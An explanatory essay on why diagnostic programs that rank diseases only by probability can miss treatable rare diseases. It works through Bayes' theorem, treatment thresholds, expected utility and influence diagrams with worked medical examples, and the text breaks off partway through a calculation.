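# Why diagnostic systems that report only probabilities miss treatable diseases, and how decision theory weighs treatment harms against disease harms

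## What a diagnostic system computes, and why the first ones ranked diseases by likelihood

A diagnostic system is a computer program that takes in a patient's symptoms, history and test results and returns advice about what is wrong. Researchers have built such programs since around 1960. The first were statistical calculators for a single complaint, and later ones were expert systems, which encode the knowledge of specialists. People now also ask general language models the same questions. A common output is a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, with the most likely at the top. A probability-only system returns only this list. A decision-theoretic system combines the probabilities with numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be, and recommends an action.

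A list of diseases ranked by likelihood can mislead a doctor when an unlikely disease is deadly but treatable. Suppose a student comes to a clinic in winter with fever, a bad headache and aching muscles. The program ranks influenza first, other passing viral infections below it, and bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, near the bottom. Influenza nearly always clears up by itself in a healthy young adult. Bacterial meningitis usually kills if untreated, but early antibiotics save most patients. The ranking may be correct, yet a tired doctor who reads only the top line could send the student home without considering meningitis. If the program lists only five diseases, the one that needs urgent treatment may not appear at all.

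What a diagnostic system needs to compute depends on its task. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) distinguishes three tasks. Diagnosis means inferring the probable causes of the findings. Information acquisition means choosing further tests by weighing the benefit of a more certain diagnosis against the expense, pain and risk of the test. For the student, the test is drawing spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. Treatment means choosing what to do, which here is whether to start antibiotics. Probabilities are enough for diagnosis, but deciding for or against a test or treatment also requires a judgment, stated or implicit, about how much the outcomes matter.

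### From findings to probabilities

Diagnosis, in this narrow sense, is a calculation. It starts from a prior probability, the probability of a disease before the doctor takes the patient's findings into account, and ends at a posterior probability, the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

Here D is the disease, F is the finding, and the upright bar means "given". Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 students with fever and headache has bacterial meningitis, and that a stiff neck occurs in 70% of those with the disease and 2% of those without it. Of 100,000 such students, 100 have meningitis, and 70 of these have a stiff neck. Of the other 99,900, 1,998 have a stiff neck from other causes. The probability that a student with a stiff neck has meningitis is therefore 70 in 2,068, or about 3.4%. The finding makes meningitis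 34 times as likely as before, but it still ranks far below influenza on the list.

Szolovits explains a shortcut in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* (1995). Dividing 70% by 2% gives a likelihood ratio of 35, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by that ratio gives posterior odds of 35 to 999, which is the same 3.4%. Each new finding multiplies the odds again, so a program can take the findings one at a time, using each posterior as the next prior. Between steps, it can consider which finding would be most useful to look for next.

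The result of such a calculation depends heavily on the prior, which doctors often know only roughly. Henrion and colleagues give the example of mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, a much rarer cancer of the lymphatic system. The two can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, so the difference in their priors may decide the diagnosis. They answer the complaint that nobody has the exact figures by saying that a probability is a degree of belief. A specialist can estimate one from experience where no counts exist, and Bayes' theorem shows how to revise it when counts come in.

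### From probabilities to decisions

A utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person whose preferences count. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its best-known form in the 1940s, recommends the action with the highest expected utility.

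Szolovits uses fictitious numbers to work through the case of a patient whose infected foot has turned gangrenous. Death scores 0 and full health 1,000. Life without the foot scores 850, which means the patient would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. Life without the whole leg scores 700. Amputating the foot at once carries a 1% risk of death, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 850 = 841.5. Treatment with medicine offers a 70% chance of full recovery, a 5% chance of death and a 25% chance that the gangrene gets worse. If it gets worse, the patient can have the leg amputated or continue with medicine. Amputating the leg carries a 2% risk of death, so its expected utility is 0.98 × 700 = 686. Continuing with medicine carries a 40% risk of death, and its expected utility is only 597, so amputation is the better option at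 that point. Starting with medicine therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 686 = 871.5, which makes it a better choice than amputating the foot at once.

The margin is small, however. Had the patient valued life without a foot at 881 instead of 850, immediate amputation would have scored higher on the same medical facts. Szolovits advises checking how much a recommendation depends on the probabilities and utilities before acting on it, since both are uncertain.

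Decision analysts also use a smaller unit, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death. A drug that kills one patient in 100,000 exposes each patient to 10 micromorts. If someone would accept a risk of at most 10 micromorts to avoid a week of nausea, the nausea is in effect as bad for them as 10 micromorts, so analysts can add minor and fatal side effects together. But the risk of death alone doesn't determine which treatment is better. In the gangrene case, amputating the foot carries 10,000 micromorts and starting with medicine carries 55,000 (the 5% who die at first, plus 2% of the 25% who go on to lose a leg). Starting with medicine still has the higher expected utility because it gives a good chance of keeping the foot.

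### The first programs

Research on computer diagnosis included both probability and value theory almost from the start. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, a paper in *Science*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) combined them with symbolic logic to explain how physicians reason. The programs that followed mostly used probability without value theory.

Even the probabilities were hard to compute. A patient may have several diseases at once, so a program that considers ten diseases has to allow for 1,024 combinations of them. If it also considers twenty findings, each present or absent, and allows any finding to depend on any other, it needs more than a billion separate probabilities. Most early builders reduced this number to 209 by assuming that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent, which means that once the disease is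 known, one finding doesn't change the probability of another. The resulting method, called simple Bayes and nicknamed "Idiot's Bayes" by critics, multiplies the prior probability of each disease by the probability of each finding given that disease, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Both assumptions can fail in ways that matter to a patient. A stiff neck and pain on bending the head forward are largely the same sign. If a program treats them as independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 35, counting the second raises the student's probability of meningitis from 3.4% to 55%. Szolovits finds the assumption of a single disease only mildly troubling for acute illness, since two unrelated acute diseases seldom occur together, but often false when chronic disorders are involved. The list of diseases must also be complete. Because the probabilities must add up to 1,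 a patient whose disease is missing from the list will be diagnosed with one of the others.

Simple Bayes nevertheless did very well on a problem that suited it, acute abdominal pain, where seven categories, from appendicitis to pain with no apparent cause, covered almost every patient. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues applied it at Leeds in the early 1970s. Henrion and colleagues report that the program averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, while expert physicians averaged 65% to 80%. In its 1971 trial it diagnosed 279 of 304 patients correctly, while the most senior clinician to see each case was right about 242. De Dombal later took part in a far larger study. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared diagnosis and decision making before and after eight centres introduced computer aid, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients.

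Those percentages measure how often the top-ranked diagnosis was right, and they count all errors equally. A needless operation and a missed haemorrhage each lower the program's score by a third of a percentage point. Six of its errors in 1971 were patients with non-specific pain whom it classed as having appendicitis, and each would have had a needless operation if the surgeons had followed its diagnosis. Eight more were patients who needed urgent surgery for conditions the program could not name because they were outside its categories, such as bleeding ovarian cysts and a perforated bowel cancer.

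The Leeds group did not regard it as a defect that their program assigned no values to outcomes. They left treatment entirely to the clinician and likened the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard. Such values were also hard to obtain. A hospital can count how many patients with appendicitis have a given symptom, but it has no comparable record of how much worse one outcome is than another. Szolovits calls constructing such value scales very difficult in principle and in practice.

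A program that had to choose a test could do so using probabilities alone, without weighing the value of the outcomes. G. Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early builder of Bayesian programs, had his system pick the next test by looking one step ahead. A full calculation would have included the benefit of every treatment that the result might lead to. Gorry's program instead used entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the diseases, and picked the test expected to reduce it most. The method is quick and sensible, but entropy depends only on the probabilities. A test that distinguishes two harmless viruses therefore scores as high as one that distinguishes a harmless virus from meningitis, if the odds are the same.

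### The retreat from decision theory and the return

Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973), in *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, recommended decision analysis, the practical application of decision theory, to physicians as a source of strategies for complex clinical situations. Gorry also wrote a paper alone that year, *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973), in which he described the limitations of formal decision-theoretic models and argued that complex clinical problems needed new approaches. The two positions are compatible, because a method may help a doctor who has time to think through one hard choice and still be a poor basis for a program that must handle any patient.

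Many artificial intelligence researchers, Henrion and colleagues write, came to see decision theory as hopelessly intractable and not expressive enough to represent the structure of human knowledge. The early programs were also awkward to use and fitted poorly into clinical routine, so they did not gain acceptance despite their superior accuracy. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall the dilemma they saw in 1978: a full account of how findings depend on one another required vast numbers of probabilities even for a small problem, but assuming that the findings were all independent was clearly wrong. Rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion" seemed to avoid this dilemma. An expert could state them in words, and a programmer could apparently add or remove one without affecting the others.

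Diagnostic programs continued to rank diseases after their methods changed. MYCIN, a program for bacterial infections, attached "certainty factors" to its rules, and INTERNIST-1, a program for general internal medicine, suggested likely diseases using what *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991) calls a quasi-probabilistic scoring scheme. Szolovits and Pauker point out that a program needs some criterion for when the evidence is good enough to stop and declare a diagnosis, and that in purely diagnostic programs such as INTERNIST this criterion was arbitrary or absent. Some other programs did consider the harms of treating wrongly and of failing to treat. Decision theory supplies a criterion based on these harms, called a treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating.

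A better way of writing down probabilities brought researchers back in the 1980s. Gregory Cooper and Judea Pearl analysed networks in which each node stands for a disease, a symptom or another uncertain fact, and an arrow joins two nodes only if one directly influences the other. Geneticists studying inbred pedigrees had published equivalent techniques in 1975, but computer scientists had not noticed them. Most medical facts have no direct link with most others, so leaving out those arrows removes most of the billion numbers without assuming that every finding is independent or that each patient has only one disease. For example, in a network for heart disease, chest pain and a future heart attack both depend on the state of the coronary arteries, so once a doctor knows that state, the pain adds nothing to the prediction. No known method is fast on every such network, but some large ones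 can be solved quickly. Henrion and colleagues cite MUNIN, a network of about 1,000 nodes for neuromuscular disorders, which produced a diagnosis in under five seconds. Pathfinder, a program for pathologists, used the same kind of network.

Researchers returned to probability before they returned to the value of outcomes. Henrion and colleagues observe that much of the new research dealt with networks that represented only uncertain facts, not decisions or preferences. Influence diagrams, which add both, were available by 1981. By then it was harder to argue that a program had to stop at a list of diseases because nothing better could be computed, and the debate shifted to whether a program should stop there.

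Some people think the program should put numbers on the student's risk of dying of meningitis and on the side effects of antibiotics, then recommend the action with the best expected result. Others think it should report the probabilities as accurately as it can and leave the choice to the doctor and the patient, who know what the patient cares about. An older and simpler approach is to use fixed rules that experts write in advance, so that fever with a stiff neck triggers a warning wherever meningitis ranks on the list.

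## The case for weighing consequences: when an unlikely disease should be treated

Suppose a patient has one chance in a thousand of having syphilis. A program that ranks diseases by likelihood will put syphilis far down its list or leave it off, which does no harm to 999 in 1,000 such patients. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani argue in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that antibiotics may still be the right treatment, because the patient may prefer the drug's harmful effects to even a small chance of the harm of untreated syphilis.

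Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani worked on Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists identify lymph node diseases. They point out that a decision maker sometimes has to balance a large chance of a small loss against a small chance of a large one. In the syphilis case, a doctor can be right to prescribe antibiotics even though the patient almost certainly doesn't have the disease. More accurate probabilities would not change this, since syphilis really is unlikely.

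Fjellheim's *Making Simple Decisions* is a set of University of Oslo lecture slides on the simple decisions chapter of the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The slides describe a common pitfall of expert systems, which is to rank conclusions by likelihood and so disregard one that is rare but dangerous. A system that includes utilities keeps the likelihood of a conclusion separate from its importance.

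### When the likeliest diagnosis is the best one to name

Heckerman and colleagues point out that a pathologist who reports "the patient has mononucleosis" has usually made a decision, because the report commits other doctors to a course of treatment before the findings have ruled out every other disease. They therefore assign a utility to each combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist diagnoses. Some misdiagnoses do little harm. A patient with a viral infection who is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection, will take antibiotics unnecessarily for several weeks. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often lethal, because the patient's cancer goes untreated.

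Writing u(j, k) for the utility when the patient has disease j and the pathologist names disease k, the expected utility of naming k is

EU(k) = Σ P(j | findings) × u(j, k)

where the sum runs over all the diseases j that the patient might have. The best diagnosis to name is the one with the highest total.

Under this formula, ranking diseases by likelihood is enough when every wrong diagnosis loses the patient the same utility, c, compared with the right diagnosis. (Hodgkin's disease is worse than mononucleosis even when diagnosed correctly, but no choice of diagnosis can change that, so it drops out of the comparison.) Naming disease k loses c whenever the patient has something else, so the expected loss is c × (1 − P(k)). That loss is smallest when P(k) is largest, so the most likely disease is the best one to name.

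If one mistaken diagnosis does more harm than another, there will always be some probabilities at which the most likely disease is the wrong one to act on. Heckerman and colleagues describe a pathologist who puts the probability of mononucleosis at 0.9 and that of Hodgkin's disease at 0.1. Among ten such patients, treating for Hodgkin's disease would be a mistake for about nine, so it is the better choice only if missing Hodgkin's disease is more than nine times as bad as putting someone with mononucleosis through cancer treatment. It isn't clear that it is, because the treatment is painful and debilitating, and Heckerman and colleagues think that patients may differ dramatically in how they compare the two harms. The Pathfinder program's diagnostic recommendations could change significantly with the patient's utilities, so they did not allow it to recommend a diagnosis.

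The Leeds percentages counted all errors equally, so a program built to do well on such a score will name the most likely disease. Its score will barely drop if it ignores a disease that one patient in a thousand has.

### The treatment threshold

Most doctors facing an unlikely but serious disease want to know how probable it must be before treatment is worthwhile. In *Therapeutic decision making* (1975), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to calculate this treatment threshold for cases in which some doubt remains after all the appropriate tests.

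Their calculation needs only four outcomes, set out here in the notation that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues use in *The threshold model revisited* (2018).

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U1 | U2 |
| Doctor does not treat | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the probability of disease. The expected utility of treating is pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and that of not treating is pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Two differences contain everything that matters for the choice. The net benefit of treating a sick person is B = U1 − U3, and it already allows for the side effects that sick people suffer. The net harm of treating a healthy person is H = U4 − U2. Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

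EU(treat) − EU(do not treat) = pB − (1 − p)H

Treatment is better when this is positive, which happens when

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold for treatment is a 50% probability of disease only if the harm of treating a healthy person (H) equals the benefit of treating a sick one (B). If H is small and B is large, the threshold may be far lower.

Doctors can use the formula without putting a number on every outcome, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. This ratio, k, is how many times worse it is to leave a sick person untreated than to treat a healthy one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by H turns the threshold into 1/(1 + k). If k is 10, the threshold is 1 in 11. When doctors treat eleven patients of whom one is sick, the sick patient gains ten units of benefit and the ten healthy patients lose one unit each, so the total benefit equals the total harm.

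| Cost ratio | Treat if the probability of disease exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic also works backwards, from a probability to a ratio of harms. If the probability of disease is p, treatment breaks even when leaving the disease untreated is (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it. Suppose the clinic has to choose between giving the student with fever and headache antibiotics and giving nothing. Before anyone examines the student's neck, the probability of bacterial meningitis is 1 in 1,000, so antibiotics are worth giving only if an untreated case is at least 999 times as bad as a needless course of the drug. A stiff neck raises the probability to 3.4%, and the required ratio falls to about 29. Most doctors could say with confidence whether a missed meningitis is more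 than 29 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, even though few could give the exact ratio.

Whether to treat possible syphilis also depends on a ratio of harms. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of someone who would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics and $20 to avoid each micromort, which makes the antibiotics as bad as 5 micromorts. If the probability of syphilis is 0.001, treatment is right when the net harm it would spare a person with syphilis is more than 999 times that, or 4,995 micromorts, which is about as bad as a 0.5% risk of immediate death.

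### One probability, two drugs

Side effects alone can determine whether an unlikely disease should be treated. In an example with invented numbers, a patient has a 0.001 probability of a disease that, untreated, is as bad as 50,000 micromorts, or a 5% risk of death. Two drugs are each fully effective against it. For any patient, sick or healthy, the mild drug's side effects are as bad as 5 micromorts and the harsh drug's are as bad as 500.

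For the mild drug, H is 5 and B is 50,000 − 5 = 49,995, so the threshold is 5/50,000, or 0.0001. The patient's probability of disease, 0.001, is ten times higher. Treatment removes an expected 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 micromorts of disease harm and adds 5 of its own, for a net gain of 45. For the harsh drug, the threshold is 500/50,000, or 0.01, which is ten times the patient's probability. Treatment removes the same 50 micromorts but adds 500, for a net loss of 450. The patient should therefore take the mild drug if it is the only one available, but go untreated if the only option is the harsh drug.

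| | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm removed (micromorts) | 50 | 50 |
| Side effects (micromorts) | 5 | 500 |
| Treatment threshold | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Net result of treating (micromorts) | +45 | −450 |
| Better choice | Treat | Do not treat |

A system that reports only probabilities would give the same list for this patient whichever drug the hospital stocked. Even an accurate list is not enough to choose the right treatment, because that choice depends on a fact about the drug. A doctor may know that fact, but seeing a disease ranked fortieth gives them no reason to consider its treatment.

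A ranked list also separates diseases that one treatment would cover. Suppose five infections are each as dangerous as the disease above, each has a probability of 0.00005, and the patient can have at most one of them. No single infection reaches the mild drug's threshold of 0.0001. But if the drug cures all five, the probability that it will help is 0.00025, well above the threshold. A program has to group diseases by treatment to find this out.

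The same calculation can also show that a likely disease should be left untreated. If a patient has a 30% chance of a mild infection, and the drug is as unpleasant for a healthy person as it is helpful for a sick one, treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of infection is above 50%, so the patient should go without. Weighing consequences therefore doesn't favor treatment in general, although a system that did this for many rare and serious diseases might recommend treatment more often.

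### Why use the average?

Someone could accept that outcomes matter but reject expected utility as the way to weigh them. Fjellheim asks why an agent should maximise average utility instead of, say, minimising losses. One cautious rule would be to choose the action with the least bad worst case. In the example, the worst case is 50,000 micromorts without treatment and 500 with the harsh drug, so this rule selects the harsh drug. It would do so even if the probability of disease were one in a billion, because it ignores how likely the outcomes are.

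The formal defence of expected utility starts from constraints on a person's preferences. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If preferences meet a short list of such conditions, a numerical utility scale can represent them, with each gamble valued at its expected utility. This defence applies even to a single patient who faces the decision once, because it doesn't depend on gains and losses evening out over many patients.

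Real preferences often break these conditions. Fjellheim gives a well-known example in which most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first with both chances divided by four. No utility scale fits both choices, because the first requires $3,000 to be worth more than 80% of what $4,000 is worth, and the second requires it to be worth less. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that physicians also depart from expected utility theory, starting treatment at probabilities above or below its threshold, and that theories that allow for regret fit some of the evidence better. They think no single theory of rationality can serve every context.

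Heckerman and colleagues see such findings as a reason to build the systems. They use "normative" to describe how people should decide, rather than how they do, and observe that programs that imitate experts tend to reproduce the experts' errors. This is a good reply when a doctor has misjudged a small risk and would welcome the correction, but it is weaker when patients understand the numbers and still care about something the average leaves out, such as avoiding regret over declining a treatment.

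### What has to be true for the argument to work

The two-drug example assumes that treatment works. Suppose the mild drug cures only a fraction s of the people who have the disease. The expected harm it removes falls from 50 micromorts to 50 × s, while the side effects still add 5. At a success rate of one half, the net gain is 20 micromorts. At one in ten the gain is zero, and at any lower rate the drug does more harm than good. If nothing can be done about a disease, even a high probability is no reason to treat it, and its danger is no reason to move it up the list, though a patient may want to know about it for other reasons.

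Felder and Mayrhofer take up this assumption in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017). They observe that Pauker and Kassirer's threshold covers only the risk of being wrong about the disease, and they add the risk that the treatment fails. Their version gives the probability of illness needed to justify treatment at each success rate, and the success rate needed at each probability of illness. In the mild-drug example, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness multiplied by the success rate exceeds 0.0001. A careful user of the original formula could reach the same answer by reducing B to allow for failures, but the success rate is harder to forget when it is a separate term.

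Immediate treatment is justified only if delay is also harmful. The formula compares treating now with never treating, but a doctor can often wait and see. Suppose that everyone with the disease develops an unmistakable sign within two days, and that the mild drug, started then, still prevents 49,000 of the 50,000 micromorts. Waiting then exposes a sick patient to only the other 1,000, plus 5 from the drug. If the probability of disease is 0.001, the expected harm of waiting is about 1 micromort, against 5 for giving everyone the drug today. The threshold for immediate treatment rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and the advice changes from treating to waiting, even though the dangers of the disease and the drug are unchanged. Heckerman and colleagues describe a similar choice between Hodgkin's disease and mononucleosis, in which the doctor can treat now or wait for clearer signs, at some risk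 to the patient's long-term survival. Bacterial meningitis can kill within a day, so the student's doctor has much less room to wait. If a test could settle the diagnosis sooner, the doctor could also test first, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives separate thresholds for that option.

Finally, the probabilities have to be roughly right, which is hard to achieve for rare diseases. Pathfinder contained more than 14,000 probabilities, some around one in a million. Most came from an expert's judgment because measuring them would have taken too much time and money, but people have poor intuitions about the difference between one in a hundred thousand and one in a million.

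The accuracy a program needs depends on how far the patient's probability is from the treatment threshold. The advice to take the mild drug at a probability of 0.001 is still right if that figure is an overestimate of less than tenfold. Even a larger overestimate may do little harm. If the true probability were 1 in 20,000, the drug would remove 2.5 micromorts of expected harm and add 5, a net loss of 2.5. Underestimating can be much worse: a program that reported 1 in 20,000 when the true probability was 1 in 1,000 would withhold the drug, and the patient would miss a net gain of 45 micromorts. With the harsh drug, an overestimate does serious damage. A program that reported 2% when the true probability was 0.1% would recommend the drug, exposing each patient who followed the advice to a net expected harm of 450 micromorts. The argument is therefore more tolerant of inaccurate probabilities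 when the treatment is cheap and safe than when it is dangerous.

### Diseases defined by their outcomes

Djulbegovic and colleagues regard the threshold model as one of the most important advances in medical decision making, but they note that few clinicians use it at the bedside, partly because its thresholds can look absurd. They trace some of these results to double counting. The formula requires the probability of the disease and the value of the outcomes to be independent, and they are not independent if doctors define the disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent.

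Their main example is a patient who has had a blood clot in a deep vein or in the lungs, has taken medicine for it for 6 or 12 months, and must decide whether to continue. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 42 of the 594 patients on placebo had another clot (7.1%), compared with 8 of the 602 on the drug (1.3%), so the drug prevented about 81% of the clots that would have occurred. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold comes from dividing the harm of the drug by the clots it prevents:

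0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83%

If this were a threshold for the probability of another clot, only patients with at least an 83% chance of one should continue the drug. Doctors don't practise this way, and it would be a mistake to do so. In the trial, the drug prevented 5.8 clots and caused 4.8 bleeds for every 100 patients, so on these assumptions the average patient gains slightly by continuing. The error comes from using the chance of another clot twice, once as the 7.1% in the formula and again as the probability compared with the 83%.

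Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by changing what counts as the disease. They treat it as the predisposition to form clots, which a patient who has already had one certainly has, so p is 1. The remaining question is how high the risk of another clot has to be before the drug is worth taking. The answer is the harm of the drug divided by the proportion of clots it prevents:

0.048 / 0.812 = 5.9%

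The patients in the trial, at 7.1%, were above this threshold. The older formula gives the same advice if p stands for the probability that the patient has the predisposition, because p is then 100%, which is also above 83%. So the objection applies to a careless reading of Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, not to the principle of weighing benefit against harm.

The reformulated threshold still depends heavily on how the patient weighs bleeds against clots. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that this range fits practice guidelines well, but the comparison is loose because the guideline figures they quote (3%, 15% and 30%) are five-year risks, while the trial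 followed patients for 6 to 12 months.

Anyone building a diagnostic system would have to check each disease for this problem. Djulbegovic and colleagues think it affects heart attacks and clots in the lung, where the diagnosis is the event that doctors hope to prevent. They accept the original threshold for a cancer that a pathologist identifies under the microscope, if the utilities concern illness or death. Bacterial meningitis is like the cancer in this respect. Doctors identify it by finding bacteria in the spinal fluid, which is separate from the death or brain damage that may follow, so the student's 3.4% can go into the formula unchanged.

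## How an influence diagram reaches a recommendation

The treatment threshold applies to one choice about one disease, but many patients face a chain of choices. An early choice, such as whether to have a test, determines what the doctor will know when making the next. An influence diagram is a graph of the uncertain facts, decisions and values in a problem, from which a computer can find the best decision at each point. Ronald Howard and James Matheson pioneered these diagrams, at first only to describe problems. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, credits Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter with the first method for solving them directly.

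### Nodes and arrows

Henrion and colleagues draw the diagram for a patient with heart disease who is considering coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. The patient is at risk of a heart attack, but the operation can also kill. The doctor can first order an angiogram, which produces images of the arteries. The diagram has four kinds of node.

| Kind of node | Shape | What it stands for | Examples in the bypass diagram |
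|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rectangle | A choice between actions | Whether to do an angiogram; whether to operate |
| Chance | Circle or oval | An uncertain fact, with its probabilities | Coronary artery disease, chest pain, angiogram result, heart attack, years of life |
| Deterministic | Double circle | A quantity that follows exactly from other nodes | Total cost |
| Value | Diamond | The utility of each outcome | The patient's trade-off between length of life, quality of life and cost |

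The cost is the sum of the bills for the angiogram, the operation and any hospital stay after a heart attack. The total is uncertain in advance only because nobody knows whether a heart attack will happen.

An arrow into a chance node or the value node means that the probabilities or utilities at its head depend on the fact or decision at its tail. Years of life, for example, depend on whether the patient has a heart attack and whether surgeons operate. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker will know the fact at its tail before choosing. In the bypass diagram, such arrows run from chest pain and the angiogram result to the surgery decision.

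No arrow runs from coronary artery disease to the surgery decision, although the state of the arteries matters a great deal to that decision. Such an arrow would mean that the doctor knew the state of the arteries for certain, but chest pain and the angiogram only provide evidence about it. An analyst who drew the arrow by mistake would get a recommendation that relies on knowledge no real doctor has.

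Experts can check the diagram's arrows before anyone supplies numbers, such as a 25% chance that a patient with one diseased artery has mild chest pain.

### More than a Bayesian network, smaller than a decision tree

An influence diagram with only chance nodes is a Bayesian network. Without its decision and value nodes, the bypass diagram could still give the probability that a patient with crushing chest pain has diseased arteries. But it could not compare surgery with no surgery, because it would not include what the patient stands to gain or lose.

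Henrion and a colleague saw the effect of adding a value node when they built two systems for treating diseased apple trees. One used rules to recommend fungicide whenever there was reason to suspect a fungal infection. The other was an influence diagram that included the price of the treatment and the value of a healthy tree. In one case the diagram showed that fungicide was barely worth using, which went against the expert's intuition. He looked into the discrepancy and changed his mind. This doesn't prove that the diagram was right, but its conclusion followed from opinions he held more firmly than his intuition about the treatment.

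Analysts can also lay out a problem as a decision tree, in which every possible scenario is a separate path. The choice between amputating a gangrenous foot and trying medicine makes a small tree. With 50 facts and decisions, each with two possible values, a tree would need 2^50 paths, more than a quadrillion. An influence diagram needs only one node for each fact or decision, plus a value node. Each node's table covers only the combinations of values for the nodes that point to it, so the tables stay small if few nodes point to any one node.

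A tree also requires probabilities in the order in which the doctor learns the facts. A doctor sees symptoms before knowing the disease, so the tree needs the probability of the disease given the symptoms. Specialists usually find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, and an influence diagram can use those estimates directly.

The diagram is compact, but it requires every scenario to contain the same facts and decisions. A patient who has no angiogram has no angiogram result, so the result node needs an extra value meaning "not done". In a tree, the analyst leaves out the branches for the result. Shenoy considers influence diagrams awkward and inefficient for problems in which the scenarios differ greatly.

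### Working backwards from the last decision

A program solves the diagram from the last decision back to the first, because the value of an early decision depends on what the doctor will do later.

1. Average the utility over everything that the decision maker will not know when making the last decision.
2. For each thing that the decision maker might know at that point, find the action with the highest average.
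3. Replace the decision with the utility of its best action, then do the same for the decision before it.

Shenoy works through a small medical example. A disease causes a harmful state in the body, and that state causes a symptom. The doctor sees only the symptom and must decide whether to treat. One patient in ten has the disease. The harmful state occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 15% of those without it, and the symptom occurs in 70% of people in the harmful state and 20% of others. The utilities run from 0 to 10.

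| | State and disease | State only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The arrows run from disease to state to symptom, but the doctor reasons from the symptom back to its causes. The program therefore reverses the arrows by applying Bayes' theorem to two nodes at a time, an operation called arc reversal. To reverse the arrow from disease to state, it first calculates that 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 of patients have both the disease and the state, and 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 have only the state. Adding these gives the overall probability of the state, 0.215. Dividing 0.08 by 0.215 gives a 37% probability of disease for a patient in the harmful state. In a larger diagram, each of the two nodes would also gain the arrows that ran into the other, which preserves the dependences between facts.

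The program can now average over the disease and delete its node. For a patient in the harmful state, treatment scores 0.372 × 10 + 0.628 × 6 = 7.49 and no treatment scores 1.26. For a patient who isn't in that state, treatment scores 4.10 and no treatment scores 9.77. Reversing the arrow from state to symptom gives a 49% probability of the harmful state for patients with the symptom and 9% for those without it. Averaging over the state then leaves scores that depend only on the symptom and the treatment decision.

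| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the symptom | 5.76 | 5.60 |
| Patient does not have the symptom | 4.42 | 8.98 |

The best policy is to treat only patients who have the symptom. About 31% of patients have it, so the policy has an expected utility of 0.3075 × 5.76 + 0.6925 × 8.98 = 7.99. A patient with the symptom has only a 20% chance of having the disease and a slightly less than even chance of being in the harmful state, but treating them still has a slightly higher expected utility than not treating them.

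A decision tree gives the same answer but takes 59 arithmetic operations, while the diagram takes 49. The diagram needs fewer because it calculates with two or three nodes at a time instead of with whole scenarios. Saving ten operations hardly matters here, but in a problem with dozens of facts, calculating this way can determine whether a computer can solve it.

### Adding a test to the two-drug example

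The patient in the two-drug example has a 0.001 probability of a disease as bad as 50,000 micromorts. The patient should take the mild drug, whose side effects are as bad as 5 micromorts, but refuse the harsh one, whose side effects are as bad as 500. Suppose a test for the disease is positive for 95% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and negative for 98% of people who don't (its specificity). Having the test is as bad as 2 micromorts.

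The diagram now has two decisions, whether to test and whether to treat. An arrow of influence runs from the disease to the test result, and an arrow of information runs from the result to the treatment decision. The probability of a positive result is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.0209

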